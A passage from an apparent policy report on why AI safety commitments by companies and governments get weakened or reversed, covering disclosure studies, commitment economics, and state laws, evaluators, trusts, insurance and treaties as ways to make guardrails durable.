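The limits on chip exports have no single reversal date, because officials tightened or loosened them about six times between January 2025 and November 2026.

### Legal form

In the table, web pages generally outlasted orders, and orders generally outlasted laws, so legal form does not appear to explain durability. But time in force is an unfair test for the two statutes, because legislators had set their start dates far in the future. The parts of the AI Act that took effect early have mostly stayed in place. Its bans on the most harmful uses had applied for 22 months by early December 2026, and the EU had added to them.

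Legal form is much better at predicting how much warning people got. The three companies rewrote their own promises without first proposing the changes publicly. Supporters of the AI Act had more than a year to defend it, and the high-risk duties were delayed but largely kept. Colorado is the exception, since the final bill passed in days and removed most of what the state's Act would have required. A statute protects a guardrail because its opponents need a majority to change it, but in Colorado they had that majority, and only seven legislators voted against the replacement.

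### Competition

Companies and officials cited competition more often than any other explanation. Wildeford calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, because each can gain by being less careful than the rest. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI safety frameworks change, points out that the third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider competitors' risks when it decides whether to release a model. This framework is separate from Google's AI Principles. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have therefore all tied their safeguards in some way to what other developers do.

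Competition alone cannot explain why a company broke a promise when it did, because competition was there all along. Google had strong rivals during the years it kept its pledge, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down while their rivals kept releasing models.

In several cases, the guardrail was about to become burdensome. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when its models were close to a threshold that would have required a difficult safety case. The EU and Colorado changed their laws in the last weeks before the duties would have started. Google's pledge, by contrast, restricted the company little as long as it read the text narrowly. An approaching burden fits the cases in the table better than competition alone does. However, this explanation comes from the same few cases it is meant to explain, so it needs testing on others.

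### Changes of government

Biden's order clearly ended because a new President took office, and the Republican Party had promised to repeal it. Google deleted its pledge 15 days after the inauguration. The new political mood in Washington may have made that easier, but the company's practice had shifted years before.

Elections can change a government's priorities, but they do not explain every reversal, because officials who stay in office also change their minds. Governor Polis signed both of Colorado's laws. Within months of giving Anthropic a contract in July 2025, the administration was demanding that the company drop its limits. The same officials tightened the limits on chip sales to China in 2025 and then loosened them.

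### Enforcement by outsiders

No outsider could enforce Google's pledge, Anthropic's promise to pause or OpenAI's first framework, and each company rewrote its own text. In Europe, the duties on general-purpose models, which the Commission can enforce, stayed in place despite the campaign that delayed the high-risk duties. These cases suggest that outside enforcement makes a guardrail harder to reverse.

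Biden's reporting duty shows that the enforcer also has to be independent. The duty was compulsory, but the department that enforced it answered to the President, who could revoke the duty. Anthropic's contract shows a different limit, because even winning in court could not force the Pentagon to keep buying Claude.

The prospect of enforcement can even make a guardrail more likely to be reversed before it takes effect. Colorado's attorney general would have been able to enforce the 2024 Act, which gave businesses a stronger reason to fight it than they would have had to fight a voluntary code. Outside enforcement probably helps a guardrail last once it applies, but attracts opposition before then.

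### Removal and restoration

Google, Trump, Anthropic and OpenAI each removed a guardrail in a single day. By 4 December 2026, none of the four guardrails had returned in its old form. The table shows what had replaced them and when the two delayed laws are due to start.

| What ended or moved | What has replaced it | Wait | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty | Government testing before release | 498 days | Voluntary |
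| Anthropic's promise to pause | A delay to one training run | 279 days | Management decision |
| Google's ban on weapons and abusive surveillance | Nothing | 668 days so far | None |
| Persuasion as a danger in OpenAI's framework | Nothing in the framework, though other policies cover part of it | 598 days so far | None |
| EU duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | Most of the same duties | 16 months after the old start date, if the new one holds | Statute |
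| Colorado's 2024 Act | A narrower set of rights | 185 days after the old start date | Statute |

Part of this difference is unavoidable. A repeal needs no design, but someone has to draft a new rule and win support for it, often from the people who wanted the old one gone.

Restraint can return much faster when it is a decision about one model. After the export order against Anthropic, the government asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed it. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

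Such decisions also end quickly. The export order lasted 18 days, and OpenAI's September pause in training lasted 11. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month, but by early December the blogger Zvi was reviewing its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *AI #197*. OpenAI may well have fixed the fault, but the public has little way to tell because no published rule specifies what the company had to fix first.

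### Why famous reversals are not a sample

People know about these cases because somebody removed a guardrail or tried to. A guardrail that holds for ten years makes no news, so a list of famous reversals cannot show how common reversals are.

The first table leaves out guardrails that held, so it is compatible with very different reversal rates. Excluding the 18-day export order, four guardrails in the table took effect and later ended. They were in force for a combined 4,255 days, or 11.7 years, which gives a rate of about 34% a year. If ten similar guardrails each stood for three years without a reversal, including them would bring the total to 41.7 years and lower the rate to about 10%.

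The same problem weakens the four explanations. Competition appears in most rows, but it would probably appear just as often in a table of promises that companies kept. Studies that follow every company in a group avoid some of this problem because they include the firms that nobody wrote about.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, three months before Biden signed his order, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test models for dangers, share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models and help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. Trump's repeal of the order did not undo these commitments.

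In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all 16 companies had published about their promises by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point only if its own documents contained enough evidence, so leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

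The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the second group 45%. This could mean that early signatories were more committed, or that the White House first approached the companies whose existing practice came closest to the text.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results. The lower figure is probably right, because with 11 zeros and a top score of 66.7%, the average cannot exceed 20.8%.

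### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, 16 companies made further promises to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that they agreed not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Anthropic had made a similar promise the year before. The companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks. By February 2025 more organisations had joined, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

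In METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list that seems to come from early 2025, 11 of 20 companies (55%) had published a framework and seven signatories had not. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices.

The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter standard and found in February 2025 that most of the original signatories had not fully kept the promise. It counted Meta and xAI among them, although METR lists both as having published a framework, which is the easiest part of the promise to keep and to count.

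Companies' safety frameworks were often thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

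Stelling and colleagues also found that most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. In Seoul the companies had promised not to go ahead with a system they could not make safe, but many of their frameworks only allow them to consider stopping. Comparing versions of a framework would miss this dilution, because it happened between the promise and the first version.

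### The latest index of company practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers more than the frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. They used public evidence up to 3 June and survey answers from five of the companies.

Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D− each. The other three, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that voluntary safeguards began to erode before governments had built a durable alternative.

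The grades depend heavily on judgement, because each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also counts whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, and a careful company could do badly on both. The evidence stops before the Hugging Face breach, so the grades don't reflect OpenAI's failure to monitor that test or the pauses that followed it.

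### What a disclosure score can show about conduct

Anthropic scored 80% in the study of the White House commitments, 34% in the study of frameworks and a C+ in the index. These results are compatible because they measure different things. The 80% is based on whether the company had published evidence of keeping its promises, the 34% on how its framework compares with practice in older industries, and the C+ on experts' opinions. None of the three is based on direct observation of what happened inside the company.

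A high disclosure score shows that a company has published something relevant. That makes complete neglect less likely, since a false public claim could damage the company's reputation or lead to a lawsuit, but it is weak evidence of how well the company did the work. In the White House study, companies averaged 92% on identifying AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no such models got the points anyway. OpenAI earned its point for advancing safety research based on evidence up to the end of 2024, the year it dissolved its Superalignment team.

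Low scores are just as ambiguous. Only one of the eight White House commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. A zero may therefore mean that a company did nothing, did the work privately, or published a document the researchers missed.

Evidence about companies' conduct has to come from people with inside access, court cases or accidents. The breach at Hugging Face exposed a gap in OpenAI's internal monitoring that no score for published documents could have measured. Anthropic's policy comes somewhat closer to testing conduct. Williams and Freund note that a third party reviews the company's compliance with its main procedural commitments each year. This review can establish that Anthropic published a report on time, but not that the report's conclusions were right.

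### What a base rate would need

To measure how often guardrails fail, a researcher would need a full list of commitments (including forgotten ones), a dated copy of every version of each, and a fixed rule for deciding when a rewrite counts as weakening a commitment.

Zhu has come closest to this for safety frameworks, by collecting almost every public version from 12 developers and comparing 12 pairs of successive versions, one commitment at a time. Under Zhu's rule, a change counts if it alters any of six things:

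- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how strong the obligation is
- what the company will disclose
- what must follow from a given result

For example, a change from "will" to "may" counts, but new wording of equal force does not. If a commitment becomes stronger in some ways and weaker in others, Zhu counts it as weaker.

Of 306 such changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75%, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. That does not mean that companies weakened three-quarters of their promises, because many promises did not change. Zhu's counts for the earlier versions add up to 536 commitments, which puts the share at about 43% per revision. It varies widely:

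| Revision | Commitments before | Weakened, removed or moved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 69 | 56 | 81% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 41 | 30 | 73% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 15% |
| All 12 pairs | 536 | 230 | 43% |

The 43% figure is probably too high for a typical revision, because the 12 pairs leave out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published marked-up comparisons. Zhu checked one of these separately and found only five material changes among 61 commitments. Including that revision would lower the overall share to about 39%. The companies also added 173 new commitments across the 12 pairs, so a framework can grow even when many of its existing commitments are weakened.

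The study also shows that dated copies matter because companies' own accounts of their revisions are incomplete. These accounts left out 64% of the changes on a strict reading and 30% on a lenient one, which requires them only to name the general subject of a change. On the strict reading, companies omitted 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. For instance, OpenAI's 2023 framework promised to keep enabling external research and government access. The 2025 version made outside evaluation optional, but OpenAI's list of 12 changes does not mention this. Developers also replaced nine files without changing the version number, so a researcher who relied on version numbers would have missed those edits.

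Other people need to check these figures. AI models did much of the classification under Zhu's direction, and no second person classified the changes independently. All the models were versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies in the study. When different Claude models repeated part of the work, their answers often differed on whether a company had fully announced a change, but they still classified most changes as weakening a commitment. The method also gives a promise to pause the same weight as a promise to keep a list up to date.

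Researchers could apply the same rule to company principles, executive orders and laws by counting each duty as a separate commitment. Contracts would be the hardest to include, because outsiders cannot count commitments they have not seen. For example, the full terms of Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon are not public.

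## Ways to make a commitment harder to reverse, and what they cost

Several of the guardrails that companies and governments later reversed were easy to announce and became hard to keep only later. Anthropic made its promise to pause in 2023, when none of its models was close to requiring one. The European Union and Colorado passed laws whose main costs were about two years away. A commitment lasts only if whoever made it still has a reason to keep it once it becomes a burden. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and their explanation does not assume that anyone was dishonest at the start.

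### Why a sensible promise can fail

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argued that a government that always does what is best at the moment can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once the houses exist, its best choice is to pay for dams to protect them. People foresee this, so they build. If the government could rule out the dams in advance, people wouldn't build there and it wouldn't have to pay for dams.

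Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment (u) depends on the gap between the inflation people expect (xᵉ) and the inflation they get (x):

u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x)

Here u* is the normal rate of unemployment and λ is a positive number. A government that has promised stable prices can cut unemployment by surprising people with inflation. But people know this and expect inflation, so it doesn't surprise them. Prices rise, and unemployment stays at u*.

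A plan is time-inconsistent when it looks best in advance but is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Promises to pause AI development have this problem. A company that makes one gets much of the benefit early, because the promise helps it recruit cautious researchers and persuade legislators that a law can wait. By the time the dangerous model arrives, the company has already received most of that benefit but still faces the losses from stopping. Outsiders who expect this will give the promise little weight from the start.

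According to Fischer (1988), economists until 1977 had seen discretion as seemingly at least as good as any rule, since a policymaker with discretion could always do what the rule would have required. Kydland and Prescott changed their minds by arguing that a policymaker can gain from giving up discretion, because other people behave differently towards someone who cannot change course.

Thomas Schelling had made a similar point about bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He noted that the law gives corporations the "right" to be sued. This right helps a company because accepting a penalty for breaking its word lets it make promises that others will rely on. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract.

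Governments have a harder time binding themselves, because they control the courts and the law. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast studied how England solved this problem. Its kings had often failed to repay loans on time, and Charles II suspended most repayments in 1672. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, and judges later gained protection from dismissal by the king. Lenders came to trust the government far more, and its debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697.

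Later historians have questioned how much the new institutions achieved by themselves. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that British borrowing costs stayed high for decades. David Stasavage argued that lenders trusted the government most when the Whigs, the party closest to them, controlled Parliament. If he is right, a veto protects a promise only when the people who hold the veto want the promise kept.

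### A condition for keeping a promise

A company that looks only at its own interests will keep a promise when:

C < R + q × L

C is what the company gives up by keeping its commitment. R is the reputational loss it expects from breaking it, L is the legal penalty, and q is the chance that someone enforces the penalty.

Suppose a company has promised to delay a dangerous model for three months while it builds safeguards. The delay would cost it $200 million in sales. Breaking the promise would cost it $300 million in lost trust, plus a 50% chance of a $1 million fine. The company waits because the expected cost of breaking the promise, $300.5 million, is higher than the cost of the delay.

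Now a rival finishes a similar model. If only one company sells, it takes $100 million worth of business from the other each month. Waiting while the rival sells would therefore cost the company $500 million, so it breaks its promise, even though the model is as dangerous as before. The table shows how different commitments would work in this example.

| Situation | Cost of keeping the promise | Cost of breaking it | Result |
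|---|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | $200 million | $300.5 million | The company waits |
| A rival sells a similar model | $500 million | $300.5 million | The company breaks its promise |
| A rival sells a similar model, and the promise lapses when that happens | None | None | The company sells too, without breaking its word |
| Each company promises to wait while the other does, and would discover a breach within two weeks | $250 million | $300.5 million | Both wait |
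| A law requires both to wait, with a $500 million fine and a 50% chance of enforcement | $500 million | $550 million | Both wait |

A promise that a company can drop because of competition protects its reputation but not the public. Matching promises by two rivals work better, because a company that cheats soon loses its advantage. The cheater would recover its $200 million in delayed sales, but it would take $100 million a month from its rival only until the rival noticed and released its own model. The arrangement holds if each company can detect cheating within about a month. If detection took the full three months, cheating would be worth $500 million and both promises would probably fail.

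The law works without that trust if the fine is large enough. With a 50% chance of enforcement, the fine must exceed about $400 million. Both companies then wait, so neither takes the other's customers, and each loses only the $200 million in delayed sales.

### State laws on published frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

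California's SB 53, which came first, requires a company's framework to cover ten subjects, including how the company sets danger thresholds, protects model weights and manages risks from using its own models internally. The law also bans materially false statements about whether a company is following its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that ignores its framework while claiming to follow it therefore commits a second violation. Employees who assess serious risks can report problems to the state's attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it.

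New York replaced the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act 98 days after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, before it had applied to anyone. Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025, having already agreed with legislators to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the first version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, says the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

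The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to administer its rules, and developers pay for it. Because the office has a source of money besides general taxes, it may be harder to weaken through budget cuts. Large developers must file a current disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in New York, but the statement covers matters such as owners and contact details, so the office cannot use it to decide whether a model is safe.

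Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that predates the one the governor signed, gives auditors access to unredacted documents and prohibits payments that depend on the result. It also requires the company to publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, though the company may redact trade secrets and security details. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the dates on which the duties start, and Carahsoft, a technology vendor, summarises the penalties.

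| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final text signed | 29 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for publishing a material change to a framework | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
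| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

These penalties are far too small to change the result in the earlier example, since the fines would not come close to $400 million unless a court counted hundreds of separate violations. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that legislators cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* also reports a tenfold cut in New York, where the original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Even the original fines would have been small compared with the cost of a long delay.

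The laws mainly make a broken promise easier to discover and harder to deny. They do little to stop a company from weakening the promise first. A developer with an undemanding framework can also pass an Illinois audit, because the auditor checks whether the developer followed the framework, not whether its safeguards are good enough.

Companies that want to escape all three laws would need three legislatures to repeal them, or one act of Congress to override them. An act with floor preemption, as in the proposed rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, would not be enough.

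### Notice and marked-up changes

None of the three laws requires notice before a company weakens its framework, but a company could promise to publish any weaker text 60 days before it takes effect. Employees, customers and legislators would then have time to object while the company could still change its mind. The notice should include a redline, which marks every addition and deletion. A summary seems a poor substitute, because Zhu found that companies' own summaries left out most of the changes to their frameworks.

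SB 53 could give such a promise legal force. A company's framework must describe how the company will revise it, and the company must follow the framework. If the framework required 60 days' notice before any change, changing it without that notice should count as a violation. The company could still remove the clause, but only after giving 60 days' notice.

Advance notice is a drawback when a rule turns out to be harmful or impossible to follow, because the company must keep the rule for two more months. An exception for emergencies would help, but the company would be tempted to call a competitor's release an emergency. To guard against this, the company could require outside approval for using the exception and restore the old rule automatically after 30 days unless the normal process had replaced it.

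### Evaluators inside the company

A broken promise harms a company's reputation only if people find out. In the earlier example, if outsiders would discover a breach only half the time, the expected loss of trust would fall from $300 million to $150 million, and the company would break its promise even with no rival nearby. An embedded evaluator could raise the chance of discovery to 90%. The expected loss would then be $270 million, and the company would wait.

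Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to such evaluators in September 2026, but a company that invites evaluators in can limit what they see or end the arrangement. Inspection of US nuclear power plants is a stronger model because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every plant, and the owner cannot send them away. The commission also limits how long an inspector stays at one plant, to keep inspectors from becoming too friendly with the people they watch.

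Letting evaluators read a company's research increases the risk of leaks, because each evaluator is another person a spy could bribe or hack. A company can reduce this risk by making evaluators work on its premises and its own computers, but such rules also make it easier to keep awkward evidence from them. Unless evaluators have the right to report a suspected breach without asking the company first, their access adds little to the chance that the public will find out.

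### Anthropic's trust after the stock-market listing

A company can also give someone else a say in its decisions. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, they would choose a growing share of its board and eventually a majority. Directors the trustees choose have less reason to put profit first.

According to the same description, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 may have made such a majority harder to assemble by spreading the shares among many more owners. But the new owners bought their shares to make money, and a falling share price could unite them. The voting rights attached to the new shares also matter, since founders and early investors may have more votes per share.

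Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. If such a corporation is listed, shareholders who together own $2 million of its stock can sue directors for neglecting that balance. These suits are hard to win because courts defer to informed directors who have no personal interest in the decision, and people who own no stock cannot bring them.

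The trust did not prevent the largest reversal at Anthropic, because the company only had to consult it before removing the promise to pause. A rule requiring the trust's consent to any weaker text would have let it block that change. But the rule would also have let a few unelected trustees, whom outsiders cannot remove, hold back a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps wrongly.

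### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's conditions came from public officials. A nonprofit controls the company, and attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of Delaware and California not to object when it reorganised its business in October 2025. They agreed on several conditions:

- The nonprofit would keep the power to appoint and remove the business's directors.
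- On safety and security questions, those directors would consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's safety committee could stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds allowed.

OpenAI would need an official's or a court's agreement to change these terms, so it could not drop them just by editing a web page. An attorney general can also take the company to court over them. California's attorney general showed in November 2026 that he was willing to sue OpenAI, although that case relies on consumer law.

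The conditions are weakest where they depend on people inside OpenAI. The safety committee can stop a release but is not required to, and the two boards share most of their members. A later attorney general could also ignore a breach or accept looser terms. Few other developers will face similar conditions, because the officials' influence came from OpenAI's unusual history as a charity.

### Liability and insurance

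Lawsuits by people whom AI has harmed could raise the legal penalty far above $1 million. Wildeford writes that existing law might already make a developer pay for careless development, for a system that pursues its goals in harmful ways, or for failing to take reasonable precautions against misuse. A company that drops a safeguard its competitors keep would have trouble convincing a court that it took reasonable care. Legislators can undo this pressure by granting immunity, for instance to any developer that meets a minimum standard.

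Insurance could make the cost of a reversal immediate. Suppose an insurer charges $20 million a year to a developer that tests its models and $100 million to one that does not. A developer that dropped its tests would pay $80 million more a year, even if nobody sued or complained publicly. The insurer would have its own reason to check that the tests took place.

This works only if the company needs insurance. A rich developer can pay smaller claims itself, and no policy would cover the largest catastrophes. Governments could make insurance compulsory, as the United States does for nuclear reactors, but insurers have little experience from which to price AI risks. They might overcharge small developers or refuse to cover them, which would help the largest companies.

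### International agreements

A treaty could reduce the competitive disadvantage of a guardrail by binding foreign competitors too. It would also make repeal more awkward, because a government that leaves gives the others a reason to do the same. But leaving is usually legal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The United States left its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in August 2019, six months after giving notice.

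Detecting cheating is the larger problem for AI. In the earlier example, matching promises failed if cheating took more than about a month to discover. A training run looks much like any other work in a data centre, so inspectors can't identify it as easily as they can count missiles or measure radiation. Governments would probably have to track advanced chips and let each other's inspectors into their facilities, and they may fear spying more than the risks the treaty addresses.

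### Why easily changed rules can be better

Early AI rules are based on poor knowledge, so they may not deserve the protection that the methods described so far would give them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might become dangerous, but not exactly how, or how best to test for it. He argues that a detailed law written then might have added paperwork while "missing the most crucial sources of actual risk". Anthropic therefore began by supporting laws that required developers to disclose their methods. Amodei now wants compulsory testing because he thinks the dangers have become clear.

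The record of company frameworks supports him. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold safety margin that nobody knew how to measure. OpenAI's first framework reserved its highest cyber rating for a model that could break into all software, so Astra probably would not have qualified. If both companies had made those frameworks impossible to change, Anthropic would have had to keep a nearly meaningless number, and OpenAI would have had to keep a danger threshold that took effect too late.

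Even a well-designed rule can become outdated. All three state laws use the same 10²⁶ threshold as Biden's order, so they too could miss dangerous models that developers train efficiently. As chips get cheaper, many harmless models will exceed the threshold. A developer can also avoid the rules by keeping its training compute just below the threshold. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, therefore recommends definitions that officials can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Winter and Bullock would rather have governments spend money now on expert regulators than bind companies early to detailed rules.

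Rigid rules can also cause unintended harm. Wildeford's example is the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law that requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. Full reviews sometimes take more than four years, and he argues that they have delayed clean energy projects. His example of a law that stayed more useful as technology changed is the 1991 act on telephone marketing. It banned unwanted recorded calls whatever technology produced them, so regulators could use it to fine a political consultant $6 million for robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice.

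A rule that nobody can adjust is also more likely to be vetoed or repealed in full. The California State Assembly's analysts describe SB 53 as a narrower successor to a bill that the governor vetoed. Similarly, a company manager who can correct a promise later may make an ambitious one, but a manager who can never change it will word it vaguely or promise nothing. The tenfold cuts to the fines in California and New York suggest that legislators also accept weaker terms to get enforceable duties.

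A rule that survives every election also raises a democratic objection, because it binds voters who disagree with it, including people who were too young to vote when it passed. Those who want to protect today's AI safety laws from future majorities should consider whether they would accept the same protection for a law they opposed.

These are good reasons to allow changes, but they don't establish who should decide on those changes. Kydland and Prescott's argument applies even to a well-informed policymaker with good intentions, so better knowledge does not remove the temptation to abandon a promise when keeping it becomes burdensome. It is hard to let people correct mistakes without also letting them escape a burden that the promise was meant to impose.

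### Designs that combine firmness and flexibility

One approach is to fix the main duty and leave the details adjustable. A legislature could require developers to test frontier models and withhold any that failed, while an agency decided which models counted and how to test them. An early version of SB 53 partly did this by letting the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly (2025). In the final law, the Department of Technology only recommends changes each year, and the Legislature has to pass them. New York can respond faster because it gives its financial regulator broad power to make rules.

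An agency can use the same power to loosen the rules, especially after an election. The statute can limit this by setting a minimum that the agency may exceed but not reduce. For example, it could require at least 30 days of outside testing and let the agency demand 60. Legislators need to choose the minimum carefully because it will be hard to correct.

Scheduled reviews deal with rules that have become outdated. California's first annual review is due by 1 January 2027, and New York's regulator must start recommending improvements a year later. The default if nobody acts on a review matters more than how often reviews happen. The rules in the California and New York laws stay in force until legislators change them, whereas a rule with a sunset clause expires unless legislators renew it, so its opponents can win by causing delay.

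Regular reviews can also let a company correct mistakes in its thresholds without the pressure of a deadline. If it reconsidered them every January, it would be harder to justify a sudden change in the week when a new model reached one. A framework could go further by applying a weaker threshold only to models whose training has not yet begun. The company could then learn from experience, but it could not loosen the rule for a model that was nearly finished.

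Rules can also be written so that they are easier to tighten than to loosen. Managers could add a safeguard the same day, for example, but need 60 days' notice, a marked-up copy of the changes and an outside body's consent to remove one. US federal procedure makes loosening easier in one respect, because an agency can skip the usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect if the rule lifts a restriction. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is closer to the first design. Its members can vote to speed up the phase-out of chemicals already on its list, and the vote binds every member without each country having to ratify a new treaty.

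People will disagree about whether a change tightens or loosens the rules. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite removed a duty to pause and added regular Risk Reports, and the company could have called the whole package an improvement. Under Zhu's approach of judging each commitment separately, the removal would have gone through the slow process, while the new reports would have begun at once. But a rule that is hard to loosen also preserves mistakes. Over ten years a company could collect dozens of outdated tests that take up staff time, and managers who expect this may hesitate to add a useful test.

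A smaller promise avoids some of these problems. In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost $500 million once a rival was selling a similar model, and the company broke its promise. A one-month delay would cost a third as much, about $167 million. That is well below the $300.5 million cost of breaking the promise, so the company would keep it even while the rival went ahead, and outsiders would have reason to believe the promise. But if the missing safeguard took three months to build, the model would go on sale two months before the safeguard was ready.
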